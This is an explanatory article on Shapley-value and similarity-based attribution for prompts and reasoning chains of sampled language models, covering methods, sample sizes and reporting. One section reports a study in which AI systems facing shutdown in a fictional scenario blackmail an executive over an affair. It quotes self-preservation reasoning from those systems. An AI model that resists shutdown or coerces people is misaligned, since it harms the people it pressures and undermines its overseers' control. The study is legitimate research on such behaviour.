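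The covariances in the formula account for the mixed effects of sharing random numbers between coalitions. Chau and colleagues apply the formula to Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that give a range of plausible predictions for each input. Their formula doesn't depend on where the randomness comes from, so it also applies to sampled responses.

### Resampling chains of reasoning

A model that answers directly computes its probabilities in one fixed pass, while a reasoning model does part of its computation in text that it samples. Macar and colleagues therefore argue that claims about what caused an answer require many sampled chains of reasoning.

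A sentence's position in a chain of reasoning can also be misleading about its effect. In one experiment, a model decided whether to interview a job candidate. When its reasoning contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the final answer was "no" 99% of the time. Yet the sentence had almost no effect on the answer, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

Macar and colleagues measure the effect of a sentence in a model's reasoning by keeping the reasoning before it and sampling many continuations. In some, the sentence is present, and in others the model writes something with a different meaning in its place. They compare the two distributions of answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the distributions are the same. This would detect the phrase that replaces neutral opinions with extreme ones, but like variance, it doesn't show which way the answers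 shifted. The method scores sentences of the model's reasoning instead of parts of the prompt, and the scores are not Shapley values.

Macar and colleagues' main test was a fictional scenario in which a company plans to shut down an AI system. The system can read emails showing that the executive responsible is having an affair, and some models threaten to expose him. The researchers took 20 chains of thought from each of four reasoning models, all leading to blackmail, and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

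On the first measurement, all types of sentence seemed about equally important, partly because models often restated a deleted idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore also measured importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence", then had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. However, this selects continuations that may also differ from the rest in other ways.

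Macar and colleagues also tested whether adding a sentence to a model's chain of thought could discourage blackmail or whistleblowing. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Some were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from the same model in another context. They compared these edits with resampled sentences, which they selected for the intended meaning from those the model itself had produced at that point in the chain.

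The edits' effects on the outcome clustered near zero. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The model's immediate reactions differed less. In the blackmail scenario, it changed its plan after 62% to 65% of the edits and 67% of the resampled sentences, though it ignored 24% to 28% of the edits and 11% of the resampled sentences.

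Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate the influence of reasoning, because the model ignores or corrects unnatural text. They matched sentences by meaning only approximately, using embeddings, so some of the gap may reflect remaining differences in meaning.

In the hiring experiment, Macar and colleagues spread their samples differently. For each of eight résumés and each version of the candidate's name, they generated 500 chains and continued each one only once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each type. The result is each type's average effect across many chains, including whether it raises or lowers that chance. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified were among those that lowered it most. The names suggested different genders and ethnicities. The types of sentence that became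 more common with a particular name tended to push the decision in the direction of biases found in earlier research, although the correlation was modest (0.25).

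## Can responses be scored by their similarity to a reference?

An analyst who has only the model's text, and no particular property in mind, can compare each new response with the one from the full prompt. If removing part of the prompt changes the response a lot, that part seems to matter. Similarity scoring works with any model that returns text, but two responses to the same prompt also differ.

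### TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) applies this idea to the words or tokens of a prompt. The method uses the model's response to the full prompt as the reference. It then builds every version of the prompt with exactly one token missing, plus a random selection of other token combinations. The model responds to each shortened prompt, and the payoff is the cosine similarity between that response and the reference.

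TokenSHAP compares two texts using TF-IDF, which counts their words and gives rare words more weight. "You should buy it" and "I recommend buying it" get a low score because the only word they share is "it". llmSHAP, by Naudot and colleagues, avoids this by comparing embeddings.

A token's score is the average similarity of the responses generated with it minus the average similarity of those generated without it. A final step rescales the scores so they can be compared across prompts.

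Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested whether the method ignores irrelevant words. They inserted random words into prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and subtracted the inserted words' average score from the original words' average score. A good method should score the original words much higher.

| Source of the scores | Gap |
|---|---|
| TokenSHAP | 0.033 |
| Llama 3, prompted to rate the words | 0.019 |
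| Random numbers | 0.017 |

Random numbers don't depend on which group a word belongs to, so the gap between the two groups should be close to zero. It was 0.017, which suggests that chance could account for much of TokenSHAP's gap of 0.033. Horovicz and Goldshmidt don't report the number of prompts or a margin of error for the gaps, so the test is weak evidence that the method works.

### A different average

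Despite its name, TokenSHAP does not compute Shapley values, even if the analyst uses every possible coalition. Half of all coalitions contain a given player i, and each of these has a partner that is identical except that i is missing. Before rescaling, the difference between the two averages is therefore

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

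This is the Banzhaf value, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf used in the 1960s to measure voting power. It averages the same differences as the Shapley value but gives every coalition the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. In a prompt with ten parts, the nine other parts form 512 coalitions, and 252 of them have four or five members. These receive 49% of the weight in the Banzhaf value and 20% in the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value therefore depends mostly on prompts with about half their parts missing.

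With two players, the values are equal. To see them differ, suppose a chatbot recommends a product only if the prompt contains the customer's needs and at least one of two reviews.

| | Needs | Review 1 | Review 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Banzhaf value, rescaled to total 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

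The Banzhaf value lacks efficiency, meaning the players' values need not sum to the total payoff. Rescaling fixes the sum but does not recover the Shapley values. Banzhaf and Shapley values always rank players in the same order when there are at most three, but the rankings can differ with four or more.

If the analyst uses only the prompts with one token missing, TokenSHAP ranks the tokens exactly as leave-one-out does. (The published pseudocode never goes beyond these prompts, because it caps their number at n. This is probably a misprint, since the experiments use more.)

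### The noise floor

A prompt might yield two kinds of response equally often, with a similarity of 1 between responses of the same kind and 0.4 between responses of different kinds. A fresh response to that prompt matches the reference's kind half the time, so its average similarity to the reference is 0.7. The shortfall of 0.3 from a perfect score is the noise floor, the difference that sampling alone produces between responses to the same prompt.

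Suppose that the prompt consists of n words, none of which affects the response. Every shortened prompt scores 0.7 on average. But if the analyst also uses the reference as the full prompt's response, they are comparing a text with itself, and the full prompt scores 1. Adding the last word then seems to raise the payoff by 0.3. Each word comes last in 1/n of the orders, so each receives a Shapley value of 0.3/n despite having no effect, or 0.03 in a ten-word prompt.

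This error adds the same amount to every credit, so on average it doesn't change their order, but it makes irrelevant words look important. Suppose only one of the ten words matters, and the average similarity of a fresh response is 0.7 with it and 0.5 without it. That word should receive 0.2 and the others nothing. With the self-comparison, it receives 0.23 and the other nine receive 0.03 each. Together, the nine irrelevant words receive 0.27, more than the word that matters.

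The same error affects other attribution rules differently. Leave-one-out compares every shortened prompt with the full one, so each irrelevant word receives the whole 0.3. The Banzhaf value gives the full prompt so little weight that each of ten words receives only 0.0006. TokenSHAP therefore largely avoids the problem, but its rescaling can make small random differences look large when no word matters.

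To remove the error, the analyst generates a second, independent response to the full prompt and scores that one against the reference. The payoff is then

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[s(y, y')\bigr], \qquad y \sim p(\cdot \mid S), \quad y' \sim p(\cdot \mid N)$$

where s is the similarity, y is a response to the coalition, and y′ is an independent response to the full prompt. In the ten-word example, the full prompt now averages 0.7 like every other coalition, so irrelevant words receive zero on average. This is an expected payoff, so its exact Shapley values have all four properties.

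The credits also depend on which reference is chosen. In the shop example, suppose two responses have a similarity of 1 if they agree on whether to recommend the product and 0.4 if they don't. If the reference recommends it, the credits are 0.30 for the customer's needs (A) and 0.12 for the review (B). If the reference doesn't, they are −0.30 and −0.12, and the full prompt produces such a response 20% of the time. Each pair of credits correctly describes what makes a response resemble its reference, but an analyst who draws only one reference, and gets one that doesn't recommend the product, could conclude that the review discourages a recommendation.

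Averaging over many references gives 0.18 and 0.07, which restores the signs, but it can hide real changes. In the example with two equally common kinds of response, suppose that removing a word makes the model always give the first kind. The new responses match half of the references, so the average similarity is still 0.7. The comparison adds nothing to the word's credit, even though removing the word eliminated the second kind of response. Grouping the responses and explaining the probability of each group would reveal the change.

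### Other ways to compare texts

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* presents a method called MExGen and compares several ways of turning text into a number, which it calls scalarizers. One is the log probability of the original response, as in fixed-response scoring. The other five need only text:

| Scalarizer | How it compares the new response with the original |
|---|---|
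| Embedding similarity | Cosine similarity between one embedding for each text |
| BERTScore | Matches the tokens of the two texts, using embeddings that depend on context |
| BARTScore | Probability that a second model would write the original when given the new response |
| SUMM | Like BARTScore, with a summarization model; based on the SHAP library's text-only mode |
| Entailment | Log odds that one text implies the other, according to a second model |

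MExGen first assigns credit to whole sentences, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words, so long documents need fewer model calls. The analyst can combine it with leave-one-out, with a local version of Shapley values that removes only neighbouring units together, or with C-LIME. C-LIME fits a linear model to about ten shortened inputs per unit, each missing no more than three units.

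The scalarizers agreed only partly. In the 2024 preprint, the rank correlation between attributions based on BERTScore and on SUMM was 0.75 for news summaries and 0.83 for answers to questions. Attributions based on log probability differed most from the others. Their cosine similarity to those based on SUMM was about 0.61 for the summaries and 0.78 for the answers, although SUMM is meant to stand in for the model's own probabilities. Attributions based on BERTScore were the closest to those based on log probability for the summaries, and were as close as those based on SUMM for the answers.

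The researchers then removed the highest-rated parts of each input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how far the score fell. A larger number in the table means the method found parts with more influence on the output. The last column shows results for PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text.

| Model and task | C-LIME | Local Shapley | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
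| DistilBart, short news summaries | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Flan-UL2, short news summaries | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| DistilBart, longer news summaries | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Flan-UL2, longer news summaries | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Flan-T5-Large, questions | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

Local Shapley values beat PartitionSHAP in every row, but the margin was clear only for DistilBart. For that model, even leave-one-out did much better than PartitionSHAP, so part of the advantage may come from dividing the text into sentences and phrases instead of clusters of tokens. All three models are small or old by current standards. The 2025 conference version of *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* adds a comparison with models that explain their own answers, including DeepSeek-V3, and finds MExGen more faithful.

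The preprint recommends log probability when it is available, because attributions based on it did well whichever score the researchers used to evaluate them. But in a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 55% to 60% thought that BERTScore gave the better account of how the model had produced a summary, while 34% to 35% chose log probability. The researchers point out that the survey measures only how faithful an explanation seems.

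MExGen treats the model as a function that returns one text for each input. If the model samples its responses, the text-only scalarizers mix the effect of the prompt with sampling noise. Leave-one-out uses the original response as both the reference and the full prompt's output. Comparing the response with itself inflates the full prompt's similarity score, and every unit's attribution is inflated by that same amount.

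### Asking a model to judge

Another language model can also grade each response. This requires no reference, and the analyst can tell the grader which differences to ignore. But the grades may still depend on wording.

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) studies how AI search engines could pay the publishers whose pages they use. The players were the retrieved documents. For each subset of documents, a model wrote a new answer, and a judge model graded it from 0 to 1. In one example, the judge gave one answer 0.3 and another 1.0, although both said that Connie May Fowler was a memoirist and named the same two memoirs.

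The judge gave the same grades in all ten repetitions, so averaging repeated grades would not have helped. The answer that scored 1.0 came from the same documents as the other answer, plus one irrelevant document. The irrelevant document would therefore have received 0.7 for that comparison. Generating many answers from each set of documents would average out random differences in wording, but it would not remove a bias towards wording that the extra document makes more common.

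The remedy in MaxShapley is to keep the answer that the user saw and never generate another. A model divides it into key points and grades how well each document supports each point. The payoff of a set of documents is

$$U(I) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in I} v_{i,j}$$

where v is the support that document i gives to point j, and w is the weight of that point. In words, each point counts as much as its best supporting document in the set.

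The exact Shapley value of this payoff is simple to calculate. If three documents support a point with grades of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, all three provide the first 0.3 of support, so each gets 0.1. The top two provide the next 0.3, so each gets another 0.15. Only the best document provides the last 0.4, so it gets all of that. Their total credits are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.65, which add up to 1.

Patel and colleagues compared the top-ranked documents with those that human annotators had marked as relevant. On one set of questions, the overlap was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, and MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values from graded answers. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to reach a similar overlap.

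The grades still come from a language model and may depend on wording, but every coalition now uses the same stored grades. More importantly, MaxShapley's credits now measure how well a document supports the answer, not whether the document changed it. A page containing the fact that Fowler wrote memoirs gets full credit even if the model had already learned this and would have given the same answer without the page. These credits may be a fair way to pay publishers, but they don't explain how the model behaves.

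### Testing a change against the noise floor

Before attributing an effect to part of a prompt, an analyst can check whether changing that part shifts the responses by more than the noise floor. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024) introduced a test for this, distribution-based perturbation analysis, in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*. They revised it in a 2025 paper, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*.

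The analyst samples k responses to the original prompt and k to the changed one, then computes two sets of similarities. The first set compares the original prompt's responses with one another, which measures the noise floor. The second compares them with the changed prompt's responses. With k = 10, the first set has 45 similarities and the second has 100. The effect size is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets, which measures how much their distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

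A permutation test then shows whether an effect of that size could be due to chance. If the change has no effect, it doesn't matter which prompt each response came from. The analyst therefore pools all 2k responses, splits them at random into two groups of k, and recomputes the effect size. After B random splits, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of splits with an effect at least as large}}{1 + B}$$

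If 19 of 999 splits match or exceed the real effect, the p-value is 0.02. The shuffling reuses the same responses, so it needs no further model calls.

The 2024 version shuffled the similarities instead of the responses. This is invalid because one unusual response lowers every similarity in which it appears, so the similarities are not independent. The 2025 version corrects this error.

Rauba and colleagues tried the test on nine models by asking a medical question and adding instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". None of the four medical roles significantly changed the responses of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, but two of the four non-medical roles significantly changed GPT-4's responses and three significantly changed GPT-3.5's. For Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, only three roles significantly changed the responses, all of them medical. Rauba and colleagues take such results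 as a sign that smaller models are less robust.

The effect sizes are hard to interpret on their own. For GPT-4, the effect of 0.22 for "doctor" was not significant, but the effect of 0.32 for "comedian" was. Two finite samples almost always differ, so the effect size is above zero even when nothing has changed. More tests also produce more false positives. Of the experiment's 72 comparisons, 18 were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce about four. Rauba and colleagues recommend dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so an analyst who tests ten words would require a p-value below 0.005 for each.

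If the original prompt produces two equally common kinds of response and the changed prompt produces only one of them, the test can miss the change, as similarity scoring can, because half of the pairs match in both sets of similarities. Comparing the changed prompt's responses with one another would reveal the change, because all of those pairs match.

### When harmless rewordings fail the test

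Even a valid test can flag changes that nobody cares about. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician Ronald Fisher was great, and allowed only "yes" or "no". With "RA Fisher" in the question, the model answered "yes" about 87.0% of the time. With "R.A. Fisher", it did so about 94.8% of the time. (One caption also gives the second question a slightly different ending, so the dots may not be the only change.)

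Acharyya and colleagues sampled 168,700 responses to each question, and a standard test rejected the hypothesis that the two rates were equal. At these rates, though, a few hundred responses to each question would usually be enough to detect the difference.

Their correction widens the definition of "no change". The user lists rewordings that should count as equivalent, such as "Prof. R.A. Fisher worked as a statistician". The test then estimates the rate of "yes" for a random selection of m rewordings and for the changed question, and computes

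$$T = \min_{j \le m} \lvert \hat p_j - \hat p' \rvert$$

Here p̂ⱼ is the estimated rate for rewording j, and p̂′ is the rate for the changed question. The test reports a difference only if p̂′ is far from p̂ⱼ for *every* harmless rewording. One run used 26 rewordings with about 192,000 responses each and required a gap of more than 0.085.

With this test, adding the dots rarely counted as a change. Replacing "statistician" with "eugenicist" did count, and so did "geneticist" when the sample was large enough. The experiment took more than 20 million model calls and cost about $200 on a rented chip. So far, the method covers only yes/no responses. Its error guarantee also assumes that the rates of the rewordings are spread evenly over a range, which was not true of the Fisher questions.

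For attribution, whether to make this correction depends on what the analyst wants to know. The dots do change how Llama 3 answers, so an engineer debugging the model should see credit assigned to them. But someone who wants to know whether the *content* of a sentence matters needs a comparison with rewordings, because removing a sentence changes both the content and the form of the prompt. If rewordings that keep the meaning of the shop's review moved the recommendation rate by up to 0.08, the review's credit of 0.2 would still be larger than the effect of rewording, but a credit of 0.05 would not, however precisely it was measured.

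## How many samples does a stable attribution need?

An estimated credit can be wrong because the analyst tried only some of the coalitions, because the sampled responses were unrepresentative, or because the scorer scored them incorrectly. Trying more coalitions reduces the first error and drawing more responses reduces the second, but neither reduces the scoring error.

### Three sources of error

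In the shop example, part A adds 0.4 to the chance of a recommendation if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second. A's true credit is the average, 0.5, so an analyst who knew the exact payoffs but tried only one order would be off by 0.1. Trying both orders removes this coalition error. But if the analyst has only one yes/no response per coalition, the estimate of A's credit still has a standard error (the typical size of a random error) of 0.41.

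A margin of error may cover only one of these. Yang and colleagues, for example, take the stored payoffs as given and analyse only the coalition error. In the shop example, such a margin would be zero once the analyst had tried both orders, even if every stored response was atypical.

Collecting more responses does not remove scoring error. Suppose the scorer mislabels 5% of recommendations as refusals to recommend, and 5% of the other responses as recommendations. Every measured rate becomes 0.05 + 0.9p, where p is the true rate, so the credits shrink from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.45 and 0.18. An analyst who has estimated the error rates by checking some scores by hand can correct the credits by dividing them by 0.9. If the error rates depend on which parts are present, the correction is harder, and the errors can change which part ranks first.

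### Draws for two parts

With k responses per coalition, the standard errors in the shop example are

$$\mathrm{SE}(\phi_A) = \sqrt{\frac{0.165}{k}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\phi_A - \phi_B) = \sqrt{\frac{0.41}{k}}$$

The gap between the credits is v(A) − v(B), so its variance is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 for a single draw.

| Responses per coalition | Standard error of A's credit | Standard error of the gap |
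|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A's true credit is 0.3 higher than B's. With one response per coalition, A comes out ahead in 40% of experiments, and with 20 it does so in about 97%. Twenty responses per coalition are therefore usually enough to rank the two parts, but measuring A's credit to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 250 per coalition, or 1,000 in all. Halving that margin would take four times as many. Sharing random numbers between coalitions can reduce the number of responses needed, though it helps much more with B's credit than with A's.

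### Covert and Lee's estimator

Longer prompts have too many coalitions to try them all. Covert and Lee adapted KernelSHAP to games with random payoffs, and their method needs only one random outcome for each sampled coalition. Applied to a chatbot, it has four steps:

1. Estimate the average payoffs of the empty and full prompts from many responses. The difference between them fixes the total of the credits.
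2. Pick one of the other coalitions at random. If the prompt has n parts, a coalition of size s comes up with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), and all coalitions of the same size are equally likely.
3. Draw one response to that coalition and score it.
4. After m coalitions, find the credits that best predict the scores.

In a ten-part prompt, 39% of the sampled coalitions contain one part or nine, and only 7% contain five. The last step is a regression:

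$$\min_{\phi}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Bigl(\bar v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S_j}\phi_i - r_j\Bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i}\phi_i = \bar v(N) - \bar v(\emptyset)$$

Here r_j is the score of the response to coalition S_j. The prediction for a coalition is the payoff of the empty prompt plus the credits of the parts present. Single yes/no scores fall far from these predictions, but the noise averages out over many samples, and the credits approach the Shapley values of the expected payoff.

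With two parts, the only coalitions to sample are A alone and B alone. Suppose their average scores are exactly 0.5 and 0.2. These are 0.4 and 0.1 above the empty prompt's score, but the credits must total 0.7. If the two coalitions come up equally often, the regression adds 0.1 to each difference and gets the correct credits, 0.5 and 0.2. If A alone comes up 60 times and B alone 40 times, the regression gets 0.48 and 0.22, even though both average scores are exact.

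Covert and Lee reduce this kind of error by paired sampling. Whenever the analyst picks a coalition, they also evaluate its complement, which contains the parts that the coalition leaves out. In the shop example, pairing guarantees equal numbers of samples with A alone and B alone. In tests on four datasets, ordinary KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples as the paired version, with an average of about 9. Those tests used deterministic models of tabular data such as census records. Pairing doesn't remove noise from the responses, so the saving may be smaller for a chatbot.

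To estimate the margin of error, the analyst divides the samples into batches and computes a separate set of credits from each. If a part's credit has a standard deviation of 0.1 across 20 batches, its standard error over all the samples is about 0.1/√20, or 0.02. This assumes the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. Covert and Lee prove this for a variant of KernelSHAP that is correct on average, and observe it for the original. They recommend the original because it is much less noisy and almost unbiased.

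All the batches use the same estimates for the empty and full prompts, so this margin leaves out any error in those two payoffs. With 100 responses to each prompt in the shop example, the total has a standard error of 0.05, which the regression spreads equally over the parts. The analyst has to add this error to the margin separately.

Sampling stops when the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest credits. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of samples, the analyst can forecast how many samples this will take. If the largest standard error is 10% of the gap after 500 samples, it should reach 5% after about 2,000. In Covert and Lee's experiments, early forecasts tended to be too high but improved as sampling went on.

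Covert and Lee suggest a threshold of 1%, which is impractical for yes/no responses. In the shop example, it would take about 18,000 responses per coalition, compared with about 180 at 10%. The rule also fails if all the parts have equal credit, because the measured gap is then pure noise and shrinks as fast as the standard error. A fixed margin, such as 0.05, avoids both problems.

### Spending a fixed budget

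Suppose an analyst estimates A's credit by sampling m random orders of joining. For each order, they draw k pairs of responses, one with A and one without, and average the differences. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\Bigl(\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{k}\Bigr) = \frac{k\,\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_r^2}{mk}$$

where σ_c² is the variance between orders and σ_r² is the variance from the responses. The budget is mk pairs. If it is fixed, only the numerator can change, and it is smallest when k is 1. A redraw reduces only the response error, whereas a new order reduces both.

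In the shop example, σ_c² is 0.01 and σ_r² is about 0.33. Sampling one pair for each of 400 random orders gives a standard error of 0.029. Sampling 100 pairs for each of four random orders uses the same number of pairs but doubles the standard error to 0.058. Covert and Lee's experiments also support using one outcome per coalition. With paired sampling, this method converged on both datasets they tried, while averaging over all the random outcomes for each sampled coalition was too slow to finish.

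The result changes if reading the prompt is the main expense, because several responses to the same prompt can share that work. If reading a prompt costs a and generating one response costs b, the best number of draws is

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{a\,\sigma_r^2}{b\,\sigma_c^2}}$$

For a long document with a short answer, a might be 25 times b. If the two variances are also equal, five draws per coalition is the best choice.

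If the analyst can evaluate every coalition, there is no coalition error, and the rest of the budget should go to redraws, distributed unevenly. For example, if a prompt has ten parts and every payoff has a variance of 0.25, the maximum for a yes/no score, sampling one response for each of the 1,024 coalitions gives every credit a standard error of 0.11. For any one part, 86% of the variance in its credit comes from four payoffs: those of the empty prompt, the full prompt, the part alone, and everything except the part.

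Across all ten parts, these make up 22 coalitions. Drawing 20 responses for each of them and one for each of the others takes 1,442 responses and cuts the standard error to 0.039. Drawing equally from every coalition would take about 7,600 responses to reach that precision.

### Fewer parts

A prompt with n parts has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is about a thousand for ten parts, a million for 20 and a billion for 30. The simplest way to reduce the number is to use larger parts. A 100-word prompt with five sentences has about 10³⁰ coalitions of words but only 32 of sentences. The analyst then learns nothing about individual words, and merging words into sentences can also change the credits of the other parts. llmSHAP's sliding window also reduces the number of model calls, but its credits need not sum to the total.

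*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023), like MExGen, divides only the important parts of the input. It first computes credits for whole documents, then for sentences within the documents that pass a threshold, and then for words within the sentences that pass.

The method also saves generation time by using the model's earlier answers as guesses, since removing a few words from the input often leaves the answer unchanged. The model can check a complete guess in one pass, and generates a new answer token by token only if the guess is wrong.

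With ten documents and 100 random orders, standard Shapley estimation took 12 to 20 hours per question on one chip. The new method took about an hour or less. With ten orders, the time for the larger of two models fell from about two hours to five minutes.

Enouen and colleagues tested how many orders were enough by using the credits to rerank passages from a search system. The table shows how well the ranking recovered relevant passages for a public set of questions, scored out of 100.

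| Random orders | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| None (original ranking) | 84.2 |
| 3 | 86.0 |
| 10 | 87.5 |
| 30 | 88.3 |
| 100 | 88.5 |

Ten orders gave three quarters of the improvement that 100 orders gave. On a second dataset, reranking lowered the score from 80.2 to 77.3, a drop that Enouen and colleagues attribute to missing labels. Reranking raised the score when they used labels generated by a model.

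These figures do not show how many samples are needed when a chatbot's answers vary. Enouen and colleagues used greedy decoding, so there was no response error. A useful ranking also requires less precision than exact credits do. The credits they computed differ from ordinary Shapley values because a part gains credit when adding it makes an answer more likely but loses none when adding it makes that answer less likely. The credits therefore need not add up to the total effect.

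### Sparse interactions

Other methods keep all the parts and assume that only a few combinations of them matter. Any payoff function can be written as a sum with one coefficient F(T) for each set of parts T:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T)$$

In the shop example, the coefficients are 0.4 for the empty set, −0.25 for A, −0.10 for B and 0.05 for the pair. For the full prompt, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.8. There are as many coefficients as coalitions, so this form doesn't reduce the number of values to estimate unless most of the coefficients are close to zero.

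Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, report that this is common in language models. They use an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy signals, to choose which parts to mask, then decode the model's outputs to find the large coefficients. The method scales to about 1,000 parts. On long inputs, it reconstructed model outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each part a single credit.

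In one case, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people. SHAP ranked the two occurrences of "trolley" as the most harmful words. SPEX attributed part of the harm to those two words in combination with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

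SPEX still needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, learn this pattern well. ProxySPEX therefore trains them to predict the model's outputs and reads the coefficients from the trees. In two tests, it was three and five times faster overall than SPEX.

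The coefficients convert directly into Shapley values:

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{T \ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

For A, this gives −2 × −0.25 = 0.5, as before. The conversion is exact for the fitted function, but that function may fit poorly on the coalitions that get most of the weight in a Shapley value. ProxySPEX trains on random masks that keep about half the parts. In a 100-part prompt, nearly all the masks keep between 30 and 70 parts, while about 60% of the weight in a Shapley value falls on coalitions outside that range.

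*Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a correction that could help. The analyst fits a substitute for the payoff that is easy to compute, calculates its credits, and uses the remaining calls to estimate the credits of the difference between the real payoff and the substitute. The two sets of credits sum to the credits of the real payoff because Shapley values are additive. If the substitute is good, little coalition error remains, but the responses are as noisy as before.

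SPEX can fail if the important combinations are not sparse, and ProxySPEX does worse if large combinations matter but their smaller subsets don't. In their language-model tests, both methods used fixed scores, such as the probability of the original output, so it is unknown how much they reduce the number of model calls when responses are sampled.

Noise is a particular problem for methods that use earlier results to choose which coalitions to sample next. *SkillShapley* (2026), which assigns credit to the steps of a language-model agent's skill, first samples coalitions of all sizes and then concentrates on the most informative ones. Without that first stage, a few lucky results could keep the search focused on the wrong coalitions.

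### The cost of long reasoning

Reasoning models, which are common in 2026, make attribution more expensive because the analyst pays for the reasoning in every response. Sampling 20 responses for every coalition of a ten-part prompt produces 20,480 responses, or about one million tokens at 50 tokens each. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the total is about 100 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, the cost rises from about $10 to $1,000. Guessing a repeated response would rarely help, because two long reasoning texts are seldom the same.

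An analyst needs fewer reasoning texts if they average the probability of "yes" after each text instead of sampling one answer. For the chatbot with two lines of reasoning, a sampled yes/no answer to the full prompt has a variance of 0.16, while the probability of "yes" after a sampled reasoning text has a variance of 0.04, so the analyst needs a quarter as many texts to estimate that payoff equally precisely. When the review is removed from the prompt, using the probability reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.04. Turning the reasoning off would save far more computation, but the credits would apply to a different system from the one customers use.

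### What to report

Readers can't judge a credit without knowing how the analyst obtained it. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), which values nine sources of training data, gives much of this information. It evaluates all 512 coalitions, scores the same 16 stored responses to each prompt for every coalition, and states which step is approximate. It also repeats each training procedure three times and reports the average difference between the repeats, which readers can use as a noise floor when judging other differences.

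For the shop example, a report could look like this, using the two batches of 400 responses described earlier:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Payoff | 1 if the response recommends the product, 0 if not |
| Decoding | Temperature 1, independent draws |
| Coalitions | All 4 |
| Responses | 100 per coalition |
| Credits, with 95% intervals | A: 0.46 ± 0.08; B: 0.21 ± 0.08 |
| Gap between A and B | 0.25 ± 0.13 |
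| Credits in a second run | A: 0.54; B: 0.20 |

The gap between the two credits needs its own interval because their errors are related. The second run must generate new responses, without reusing the first run's cache or seed, and must draw new coalitions if the analyst sampled them. Runs that use the same scorer still share its mistakes, so the report should include the scorer's error rate on a hand-checked sample.

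## Do scores from cut-down prompts describe the full prompt?

To compute Shapley values for a prompt, an analyst has to run the model on versions with parts missing, which nobody would write. A bank explaining a loan decision can replace a missing income with other applicants' incomes, but a missing sentence has no similar set of substitutes. The analyst has to choose what goes in its place, and the Shapley values depend on that choice even when the payoff has no sampling noise.

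### What goes in the gap

Deleting a word pushes its neighbours together, which can create a new meaning. For example, deleting "green" from "He is a green hand" leaves "He is a hand", which no longer describes a beginner. *LEX-EC* (2026), a study of how language models classify personality from text, therefore replaces removed words with underscores. It avoids unrelated replacement words because they bring their own associations.

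A placeholder isn't neutral either. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a special mask token and claims that this removes their meaning without making the input unnatural. It is hard to believe that the input stays natural when most of its words are masked, since a model will have seen few texts like that.

Replacement text can keep the prompt natural, but it changes what the credits measure. In the shop example, deleting the review (B) gives it a credit of 0.2. Suppose the analyst replaces it with a lukewarm review instead, and the chance of a recommendation falls to 0.3 when the prompt includes the customer's needs (A) and to 0.05 when it doesn't. B's credit rises to 0.33 and A's falls from 0.5 to 0.43, because the original review is now compared with a worse review instead of with no review.

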